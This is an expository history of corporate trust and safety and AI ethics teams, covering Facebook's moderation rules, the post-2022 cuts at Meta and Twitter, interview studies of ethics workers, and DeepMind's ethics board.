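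Rules also helped policy staff resist pressure, because staff could point to them when a decision was challenged. In 2012 an anti-Muslim video called *Innocence of Muslims* set off violent protests. Facebook already had a written rule that allowed attacks on institutions, including religions, but not on groups of people, so "I hate Islam" could stay and "I hate Muslims" could not. Hoffman and Willner's team watched the video, found no attack on Muslims as people and left it up. YouTube kept it too, though it temporarily restricted access in Libya and Egypt. When the Obama administration asked YouTube to reconsider, both companies stood by their decisions.

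The gain in consistency is plausible but unmeasured. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, and there is no comparable figure for the years of the one-page list. Klonick compares reviewers to judges, citing experiments in which judges, and to a lesser degree lawyers, largely agreed on legal problems designed to provoke political bias, but law students followed their politics just as the public did. If people studying law full time had not yet learned to set their politics aside, contractors probably did not learn it from a training course. Whatever consistency Facebook achieved more likely came from simple rules.

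Written rules most obviously left out context. Bullying usually involves a history between two people and a difference in power, neither of which a reviewer could see. Hoffman's team generally removed a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they did not like it. He was sure people abused this rule, and he never knew whether it was the right choice. The leaked manual allowed pictures of crushed heads as long as no insides were showing. Reviewers could apply such a rule perfectly without protecting anybody, which is the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe. Facebook's accuracy checks would not reveal this problem, because they measured whether reviewers agreed, and reviewers could all make the same decision under a bad rule.

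Reviewers also lost most of their say over policy as policy writers became a department and most reviewing went to outside contractors. TSPA's *Policy Models* explains that in a small company, moderators and policy writers may meet every week to discuss difficult cases and clarify the rules. A contractor in Hyderabad could pass a case up, but only for a decision on that post. Outsourcing also kept reviewers off the companies' payrolls and without Silicon Valley pay and benefits. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation, told Barrett that companies gave a "mission-critical function" to their most precarious workers.

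Even the policy writers had limited authority. In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack, which the Norwegian author Tom Egeland had posted. It suspended his account, then removed copies posted by a newspaper editor and by Norway's prime minister. The editor protested in a front-page letter to Zuckerberg, and within hours the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to change the rules. Facebook had probably removed the picture thousands of times before, but Klonick knew of no earlier case in which the company had restored it.

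The next month Zuckerberg met employees who wanted to know why some of Donald Trump's campaign statements were still on the site even though they broke its hate speech rules. Senior policy staff announced that Facebook would begin allowing more posts that people found newsworthy, even if they violated its standards. Many employees continued to protest that the company was applying its rules unequally.

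## Trust and safety expands after 2016 and is cut after 2022

Facebook's employees were still arguing about Donald Trump's posts when he won the US presidency in November 2016. Criticism after the election, much of it about Russia's use of social media, made the company's internal disputes public, and Facebook began adding to its roughly 4,500 moderators. By October 2021, more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, according to a Facebook staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The later figure covers more kinds of work, so the two do not give an exact growth rate. Most of the 40,000 were outside the core department, which had only about 3,000 people a year later.

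Reviewers had mostly judged posts that users flagged, but from 2017 Facebook also built defenses against organized interference in elections. By its own count, it had broken up more than 150 covert influence operations by 2021, and it removed more than 5 billion fake accounts in 2020. Software must have created most of those accounts, since 5 billion is more than half the world's population. These totals indicate how active both sides were, but they don't measure how much interference got through.

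### Zoom builds a team during the pandemic

Before March 2020, Zoom's customers were mostly businesses, and one customer support specialist handled most reports of abuse. Many of these reports came from organizers of sex and drug parties who wanted Zoom to ban their competitors. In *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, who worked on Zoom's team, recall the work as "repetitive, but also predictable and manageable".

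When schools, churches and families moved to Zoom during the pandemic, strangers began disrupting their meetings with hateful or illegal material. Reports arrived faster than the staff could read them. Zoom froze new features for 90 days to work on privacy, safety and security, much as Microsoft had halted Windows development in 2002. In May 2020 it made trust and safety a separate team under an experienced lawyer. The first recruits came from marketing, legal, support and engineering, and most had never done trust and safety work. Two years later the team had 27 core members and about 35 specialists in other departments.

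Much of the improvement came from software. Users had been reporting abuse by email, and analysts' queues put the oldest cases and the most insistent people ahead of the most serious cases. The emails rarely contained enough information, so analysts had to write back to people who were already upset. Engineers replaced this system with forms that collected technical records automatically, a queue ordered by severity, and a single screen where analysts could investigate and act on cases. Analysts who had been close to burnout began to clear their queues.

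The team also tried to secure its authority early. While it was writing rules for a new service that hosted public events, it showed Zoom's executives slides of invented events that the draft rules didn't clearly allow or forbid. Each executive voted on what to do before anyone spoke, and a second meeting dealt with the cases they had disagreed about most. The team wanted the executives to endorse its principles, let it decide hard cases and defend its decisions afterwards. Their support gave the team more authority than Microsoft's response center had in 2001, but the executives could still withdraw it.

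### An occupation without a license

As the teams grew, their members began to organize across companies. In 2020 practitioners founded the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Its founding team included Alexander Macgillivray, a former general counsel of Twitter (biography in Data & Society's *Origins of Trust and Safety*). Volunteers wrote a shared curriculum for the field. In 2025 an international standard adopted the term "trust and safety".

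People in the field still disagree about whether trust and safety work is a profession. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former practitioners. They point out that the work requires no formal education, training or license, although the association, shared glossaries and university courses have made the distinction between occupation and profession less clear.

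A license would make trust and safety managers more independent by giving them professional duties that their employer did not write. An engineer can cite such duties when refusing to approve an unsafe bridge, but a trust and safety manager who objects to a new feature usually has only the employer's own rules to cite. Common standards would be hard to write because teams have different missions, even within one company. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* explains that Google Search removes results only in limited circumstances because it values access to information, while Google's advertising business has far more rules. A manager who moved between Search and advertising would therefore be right to make different decisions.

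Researchers also disagree about whom these employees serve. In a 2023 study that included 64 interviews, Denyer Willis argued that they work mainly to protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees most often said that they wanted to protect users. Both findings may be right, since people can take a job to protect users and then be rewarded for protecting the company. One interviewee had believed that the team was improving society but concluded that it did so only "as long as it benefited the business".

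Several interviewees said that other departments saw them as a cost or as people who blocked launches. They also said that automation, outside vendors and regulatory compliance were reducing their teams' autonomy. One expected that making the field more formal would "reduce the flexibility of that space". All but two of the 47 still worked in the technology sector, so the study offers little evidence about people who left it because of the layoffs.

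### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team worked on the risks the platform posed to elections. Its members, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, had an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", according to an October 2021 TIME article reposted by American Power Blog (2021). The oath could guide the team's recommendations but could not control what executives did with them.

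*Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo written by a departing data scientist in December 2020, describes how executives and other departments overrode safety staff. The public policy department, which managed relations with governments, reviewed significant changes to how posts were ranked and, according to the memo, often blocked those that could hurt powerful politicians. In July 2020, for example, the company rejected a set of changes to group recommendations. The recorded reason was that some publishers would lose readers and might accuse Facebook of bias during the election campaign.

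The memo quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who considered it a core problem that the same department wrote the platform's rules and kept governments happy. The data scientist proposed keeping the two functions separate, as many newspapers do with editors and the business side. A colleague noted in the comments that Twitter already had separate reporting lines for them.

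That same month, Facebook broke up the civic integrity team. Its roughly 300 members moved into a larger group called Central Integrity under vice president Guy Rosen, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Chakrabarti went on leave.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later told the US Senate that the change felt like "a betrayal of the promises Facebook had made" to people who had worked to keep the election safe. She told CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021) that this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest what safety required. Before leaving in May 2021, she collected internal research from a forum open to all employees. She then gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

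Rosen replied that Facebook had not disbanded the team but had integrated it into a larger one so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. His account and Haugen's are compatible, because a team's projects can continue after it loses its leader and its ability to argue as a group. Facebook's election specialists lost their separate chain of command when the company moved them into a central group, as Microsoft's security specialists had when Microsoft moved them out of one in 2014.

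A former member told TIME that many colleagues resigned and that the remaining teams had much less power. This person also thought the break-up had weakened Facebook's response to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. This is hard to test because Facebook was withdrawing some of its emergency election measures in the same period. One of these measures had limited the spread of live videos that Facebook's software predicted might be about the election.

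Some employees wanted to keep another of these measures, which they called the "nicer news feed". A spokesman said it had always been temporary, according to press coverage collected in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*. Facebook said in its 2021 memo that it relaxed the measures only when conditions became more normal, that it kept some of them until February, and that they had held back a lot of ordinary content. Holding back ordinary content is a good reason not to make the measures permanent, but Facebook may still have withdrawn them too soon.

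### Cuts at Meta and Twitter in 2022

The next cuts were mainly to save money. Fortune (2022) reported that in September 2022, with profits and its share price falling, Meta (formerly Facebook) disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had looked for ethical problems in its products. That month it also merged the staff who moderated advertisements with those who moderated users' posts, forming the group of about 3,000 people under Rosen. A department can shrink considerably without an announced cut. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2022) that Meta eliminated no positions in the merger but would probably not replace most people who left.

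Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022, three months after Peiter Zatko sent regulators his disclosure about its security. The staff cuts that followed are unusually well documented because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required the company to answer questions. The regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the company's figures.

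| Staff worldwide | Reduction after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | One third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | More than half |
| Public policy staff | Almost 80% |

The loss of engineers may have mattered more than one would expect from the total. At Zoom, analysts could not keep up with their queue until they had new software, and such software needs constant changes because abusers adapt to it. A team that keeps two thirds of its people but only a fifth of its engineers can still work through cases, though it will find it much harder to respond to a new kind of attack.

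In December 2022 Twitter also dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organizations that had advised it since 2016 on subjects such as harassment and child safety. The council could not veto the company's decisions, but its members could object to them without risking their jobs. An EU law has since required the largest platforms to have a compliance officer, but it does not set a minimum size for their trust and safety teams.

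### Meta changes its rules and automates its reviews

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program, starting in the United States, and replace it with notes written by users. It also dropped its restrictions on some criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the most important change might be a less conspicuous one, in which Meta's automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism. The company would review lesser violations only after a user reported them, so an abusive post is likely to stay up in a group whose members all approve of it.

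Shortly before this, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had replaced his head of global policy, Nick Clegg, with Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. Zuckerberg also gave a board seat to Dana White, a close friend of Trump, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg's decision to remove several of Meta's rules at once was an exception to what a professor had once told Zoom's team, that moderation is "a one-way ratchet", meaning that companies find it easy to add rules and hard to remove them. Meta's trust and safety department lacked the power to stop him, despite its size and ten years of written rules.

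NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its *product risk reviews*, the pre-launch assessments of what harm a new feature could do. Until then, human reviewers had to approve most features. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any conditions the team had to meet. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues.

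Automation could give reviewers more time for difficult cases if Meta kept enough reviewers. Its weakness is that the people who want to launch a feature supply the answers. They will not mention a danger they have not thought of, whereas a skeptical reviewer in the older process might have asked about it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a feature is unusual enough to need human review.

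Content moderation also became more automated. Meta said that AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). That headline overstates the plan. The *Financial Times* had reported that AI might take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). The change could save billions of dollars a year, and people usually still handled appeals, according to a summary of the same report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

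Meta's leaders decided to cut the size of teams by 60% because of AI. Zuckerberg changed his mind, but the episode left morale low, according to a Reuters investigation summarized by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. Monika Bickert, the company's head of content policy, arranged to leave in August 2026, Reuters reported. She said she had long been interested in teaching, so her departure is not evidence of a dispute.

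In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams" now ran content moderation, and that some had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI systems misjudged subtle cases, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

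### Measured effects on abuse

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. The average across all content can improve while decisions in Amharic or Burmese get worse, because those languages make up a small part of the total. The improvement is also modest. If human reviewers still made roughly ten mistakes per hundred decisions, the rate Zuckerberg admitted in 2018, a 13% reduction would leave almost nine mistakes per hundred.

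Twitter provides a better test of what happens after sudden cuts, because outsiders have counted posts there. Hickey and colleagues found in a 2025 *PLOS ONE* article that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after Musk bought the company than in the months before. The study is good evidence that hate speech increased under Musk, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from having fewer safety staff, because the increase began just before the sale and Musk also changed the rules and restored banned accounts.

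Companies' own measurements depend on definitions that the companies can change. Facebook reported in 2021 that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to about 0.05%, or roughly five in every 10,000 views of content. This figure counts only what Facebook's rules define as hate speech. In 2025, Meta permitted some insults it had previously defined as hate speech, so the reported figure could fall even if users saw more of them. To compare what users saw before and after the change, outsiders would need counts that use the same definition for both periods.

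### Whether the teams had drifted into politics

Some critics regard the cuts as a correction. Early trust and safety teams removed fraud, spam and pornography, but by 2020 their successors were helping to decide which political claims were false and how many people should see them. These critics argue that the teams' mission had drifted and that a private company had taken on a role nobody had given it. A Facebook employee made this argument in reply to the data scientist's memo, writing that pressure from both left and right was pushing the company to censor more and more, and that it was turning from a platform into an editor.

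One case in the memo partly supports both sides. In 2019 an anti-abortion group, Live Action, posted a video on Facebook claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Outside fact-checkers rated the claim false, but Facebook exempted the video from fact-checking after Republican senators complained. The fact-checkers' own network investigated and upheld the rating, but said the checkers should have disclosed their ties to advocacy groups. The data scientist argued that Facebook had made an exception under political pressure, while a critic of fact-checking can point to the undisclosed ties.

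Democrats also tried to influence the company. Court exhibits listed by NCLA (2023), a legal group that has challenged government pressure on social media companies, include Facebook employees' notes of calls with White House staff in March and April 2021. The list does not show whether the calls changed any decision.

The charge of drift explains the end of Meta's fact-checking program fairly well. It does not explain well why Twitter lost four fifths of its safety engineers, because their tools also catch spam, fraud and images of child abuse. It also does not explain Meta's 2022 merger, which was meant to save money.

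It is also wrong about who was responsible for much of the political judgement. In the data scientist's examples, the moderation staff often wanted to apply a written rule, but executives or public policy staff made an exception for someone powerful. Cutting the moderation staff leaves the people who made those exceptions in place. A firewall like the one proposed in the memo would have limited their influence whichever party was in power.

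## AI ethics teams and what interview studies found, 2016 to 2024

After 2016, several technology companies hired people to look for bias and other harms in their AI products. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, trace these jobs to a series of public crises, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, racial bias in facial recognition, and the development of tools for the battlefield. They call the new staff "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, the owner of a project is the person responsible for it across departments. Ethics owners had hardly any regulation to cite and, unlike colleagues who owned security or legal matters, few established methods to follow.

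### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead the next year. The team was mainly a research group, so its influence depended on what it could publish and whom it could persuade.

In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and said if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticized the company in an email to an internal group for women. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her.

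Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though internal review required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often did not enforce the two-week rule. Well over a thousand employees signed a protest letter. Whatever the paper's merits, the team was not independent in this case, because Google decided whether its researchers could put their names to a paper that criticized the company's technology. Reuters reported the same month that Google had added another review for papers on sensitive topics, involving legal, policy and public relations staff.

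Mitchell publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she was using software to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. The team had lost both its leaders in under three months.

In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its main models. The move put them closer to the engineers whose work they study, but also under the same management.

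### Microsoft's committee, office and product team

Microsoft divided its AI ethics work among several bodies. Aether, an advisory committee set up in 2017, drew on researchers, engineers and lawyers and gave senior leaders recommendations on difficult cases. It had no veto, but Eric Horvitz, one of its leaders, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. In 2019 the company added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI.

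Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked directly with the people designing products. Former members told Platformer in March 2023 that product staff often could not see how the Office's principles applied to them, and that the team's job was to show them. The team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them to product groups and left about seven. In a recording that Platformer obtained, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft eliminated the remaining posts in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

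The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests, could harm artists by imitating their work, and had suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing this, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. Microsoft also said it had been adding responsible AI staff in its product groups and in the Office. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people working on the subject, 129 of them full time. By that count, the charge that Microsoft had abandoned the work was wrong, but the count does not show whether anyone was still translating the Office's rules for designers.

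The senior post still existed in July 2026, when Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026) quoted Microsoft's "AI responsibility chief". By then the company also had staff working on AI safety in the newer sense. UW iSchool's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) profiles one of them, Steph Ballard, and introduces the work by describing how models can behave unpredictably outside their testing environments.

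### The teams at Twitter and Meta

Rumman Chowdhury took charge of Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2021. Twitter let the team publish unfavorable findings about its main product, which few companies have done. In May the team published tests showing that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favored women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter largely stopped using it. In October the team reported that Twitter's ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it studied.

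This freedom depended on executives willing to allow it. In November 2022, a week after buying the company, Elon Musk laid off nearly the whole team along with about half of Twitter's employees. He said there was no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Musk announced no replacement team, but in March 2023 the company published part of its recommendation code. Outsiders could read it but lacked the internal data needed to repeat the team's study of politicians.

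Meta's Responsible AI team began in 2019. Business Insider reported in 2023 that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying out its projects. That November, The Information reported that Meta had split up the team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said that it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that these employees would continue to support such work across the company. Much of the checking now happens in product groups and in the product risk reviews that Meta planned to automate.

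### Four interview studies

Interview studies reveal more about AI ethics workers' everyday work than dismissals and layoffs do. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked practitioners in 2019 how their companies' structure helped or hindered them. Ali and colleagues asked about organizational barriers, and Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether the work changed any products.

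| Study | Interviews | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Ethics owners and two outspoken employees, at companies with over 1,000 staff and a large presence in California | Companies fit ethics into their existing ways of thinking |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Practitioners at 19 organizations, 21 of them based in the US | Most organizations act only under outside pressure |
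| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics workers at large companies | Individuals carry the risk of raising concerns |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | AI ethics professionals based in the US | Arguments from compliance and product quality work best |

### Volunteers and their successors

Much AI ethics work was still informal in 2019. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did it in addition to their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release. Some of those volunteers risked their careers to do this, and others struggled to describe the work in their performance reviews.

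Practitioners had no formal authority, so they relied on the influence of others. One collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to important colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. This could get a problem fixed, but it worked better for harms that would make a good news story than for harms outsiders were unlikely to notice.

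Creating formal ethics jobs did not settle who should be in charge. Participants told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics overlapped with legal work, content moderation, research and product design, and that companies were unsure whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief legal counsel. One interviewee said that as companies matured, responsibility passed from engineering managers who acted for ethical reasons to directors and general counsels, who could be liable when things went wrong. The interviewee said these people had far more authority but were concerned with the company's exposure to risk.

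Metcalf and colleagues argue more broadly that ethics owners have to work within the beliefs they are supposed to question: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. An engineer who thinks every problem has a technical solution, for example, will want a tool that removes bias from a product, and may never ask whether the company should sell the product at all.

### Launches, metrics and personal risk

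Most product staff whom the ethics workers met were friendly, but Ali and colleagues found that difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their superiors expected frequent releases. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean redoing months of work. A former engineer said that no vice president wanted to defend the ethics team for getting in the way of someone else's launch.

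Metrics were another barrier, because companies rewarded employees for raising revenue or the number of monthly users, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to count. Companies carried on by default, so the people with the least data and time had to prove that a change was needed. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that earned its money from users' attention, had to show that the platform's harms would cost the company more than slowing the spread of content would, but he never saw strong enough evidence.

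Engineers sometimes asked what fairness score they needed to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was no legal standard. An ethics worker who made up a number would have given the team something it could act on, but would also have turned an open question into a routine compliance check.

The third barrier was frequent reorganization. With these barriers and no binding procedure, results depended on whether someone was willing to protest. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Participants thought speaking up was more dangerous for people from marginalized groups, and many cited Gebru.

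A few participants described a better process, in which product teams had to complete an impact assessment early on and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use." Because reviewers had a rule to point to, raising an objection was part of the job. Most participants had no such process, and several envied the checks that their companies already required for privacy and security.

### Minimum viable ethics

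Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers were quick to use any opportunity. They built reusable tools and standard procedures where they could, and appealed to compliance and product quality in negotiations. An ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study deliberately appealed to quality, hardly ever saying "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and offering instead to help them "make a better product".

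The paper calls the result *minimum viable ethics*, after the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Suppose an ethics worker is reviewing software that scores video interviews with job applicants. If the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the worker can warn the legal department about discrimination law. If it fails to understand some accents, the product is faulty, and an engineer will probably want to fix it. But the worker may think a company should not judge people's characters from their facial expressions at all. If doing so is legal and customers are happy to pay for it, the worker can't object on the grounds of legal risk or product quality.

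The dispute over Bing Image Creator fits this pattern. A tool that imitates a living artist on request does what its user wants, and in 2022 the law on such imitation was unsettled. The team was concerned for people who were not Microsoft's customers.

The strategy is still reasonable for people with little power. A bias test adopted to satisfy lawyers can protect applicants as well as one adopted on principle. Ahlawat and colleagues thought future regulation might cover more of the concerns that these arguments leave out, which would raise the legal minimum. Regulation would not help with harms that lawmakers had also overlooked.

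### How reorganizations weaken informal influence

A reorganization can take away much of an ethics worker's influence even if it cuts no jobs. Suppose a reviewer has spent a year getting to know the manager of a search product. The manager has agreed to send her each new model a month before launch, an engineer tells her which data to distrust, and a director will support her in an argument. Then the company moves all three elsewhere. The reviewer keeps her job, title and salary, but the new manager never made the agreement and may not know about it. She has to find out again whom to ask and who will support her.

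The new manager loses contacts too, but the position comes with the power to set the launch date. The reviewer's influence came from relationships with colleagues, so the reviewer has to rebuild it. A written rule requiring a review of every model would still have applied after the move.

The evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect. The clearest account in Ali and colleagues' study comes from an intern who had three bosses in three months and could not learn which projects others had already tried. Ali and colleagues infer that the same upheaval would break relationships that ethics workers had built. Rakova and colleagues' study supports this inference, since its participants said that resolving an ethical dispute often depended on a network of people who trusted them.

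This helps explain why companies and former team members describe the same event differently. When Microsoft moved most of Ethics and Society into product groups in 2022, it could correctly say that those people still worked there. Being closer to engineers may have helped some of them, as defenders of Microsoft's 2014 security reorganization had argued. But each was now one voice in a group preparing a launch, and the few who remained on the original team had to cover the products that 30 people had covered before.

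### How far the findings reach

The four studies draw on 94 interviews, and some people may have taken part in more than one study. Participants volunteered, often through other participants, so the samples include people who know each other and probably overrepresent those who see themselves as reformers. Rakova and colleagues also excluded people who only did research, so their results may not apply to a group like Gebru and Mitchell's.

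Some of the researchers worked in the industry they were studying. Rakova's co-authors included employees of Accenture and Spotify, and one was Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's AI ethics team. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google. These researchers' contacts and knowledge probably made participants more willing to speak openly, but the researchers may also have shared the participants' view of who was being unreasonable.

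The interview studies include few of the people with whom ethics teams had to negotiate. Ali and colleagues interviewed four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One, a director, said he had never needed the fairness team and that problems rarely arose because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized algorithms from his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Little can be concluded from so few acquaintances, but their replies suggest that some teams had a more basic problem than resistance, because product managers did not know they existed.

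Later studies have tested some of these findings. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners felt that AI ethics had come to be treated as more important. A change in the sample cannot explain this difference, since the interviewees were the same. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, a very different group, still found that companies struggled to put published AI guidelines into practice.

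In their review, Deng and colleagues found that the shift towards specialist jobs and set procedures went furthest at companies that considered good documentation when judging employees' performance. But more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed, from the earliest to those of 2025, reported that companies gave ethics work lower priority than building AI. That agreement is strong evidence, but weaker than 120 independent findings would be, because most of the studies asked similar people similar questions. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes its criticism of the industry more credible and its report of progress slightly less credible.

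*Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) looked back at how people had used a data ethics framework. It also found that much of the responsibility still fell to individuals because of organizational barriers and limited guidance. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many practitioners now have a formal duty to consider responsible AI, and focuses on colleagues who see no need to. Someone still has to persuade those colleagues, because the formal duty does not.

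Hardly any of this research measures whether products became less harmful. It also provides little information about the companies building the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues write that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed of the work and the size of the risks there may produce different conflicts.

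## AI safety research groups become company departments, 2014 to 2023

The AI ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Twitter examined products that people were already using or soon would be. The first AI safety researchers in companies had no such products to examine. They expected machines to match or exceed human intelligence one day. They wanted to build such machines but worried that people would be unable to control them. Shane Legg, who founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer the next year that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Several of these researchers were founders or senior scientists, so they had more influence over their companies than most ethics workers did.

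### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board, but neither company disclosed who sat on the board or what powers it had. In 2019, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reported that the two companies had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work as well as a person. One person familiar with the deal said the contract gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

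If this account is right, the board had more authority on paper than any AI ethics team, because it could keep a technology from the company's owner. But it could use that power only once AGI had arrived, and someone would have to decide when that was. The founders' seats on the board helped protect DeepMind from Google, but the board was not independent of DeepMind, because the founders ran the laboratory whose work it would judge.

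The board's outside members caused a different problem. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and then backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory that opened in December 2015. In his history of DeepMind, quoted in a LessWrong book review, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two men had used what they heard at the meeting "to double-cross him".

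DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Among other ideas, they suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. According to the *Wall Street Journal* account summarized in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google replied that the idea made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over.

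From then on, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, was a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join, according to Fudzilla (2021). DeepMind said that it still had "operational autonomy". That may well have been true of its daily research, but Google managers would now be the majority of those deciding any dispute between DeepMind and Google.

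DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before the sale, when the company had plenty of cash and did not need a buyer. Afterwards their leverage came mainly from their staff's loyalty. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google had reason to fear losing them to a competitor. This kind of leverage weakens when the leader changes jobs. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023 to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune that they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking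 down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

### The network behind *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In the mid-2010s most people who discussed the dangers of advanced AI knew each other through conferences, grants and blogs, and many machine learning researchers thought the subject was science fiction. In June 2016 six researchers tried to change that view with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and argued that researchers could study them without imagining a superintelligent machine. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

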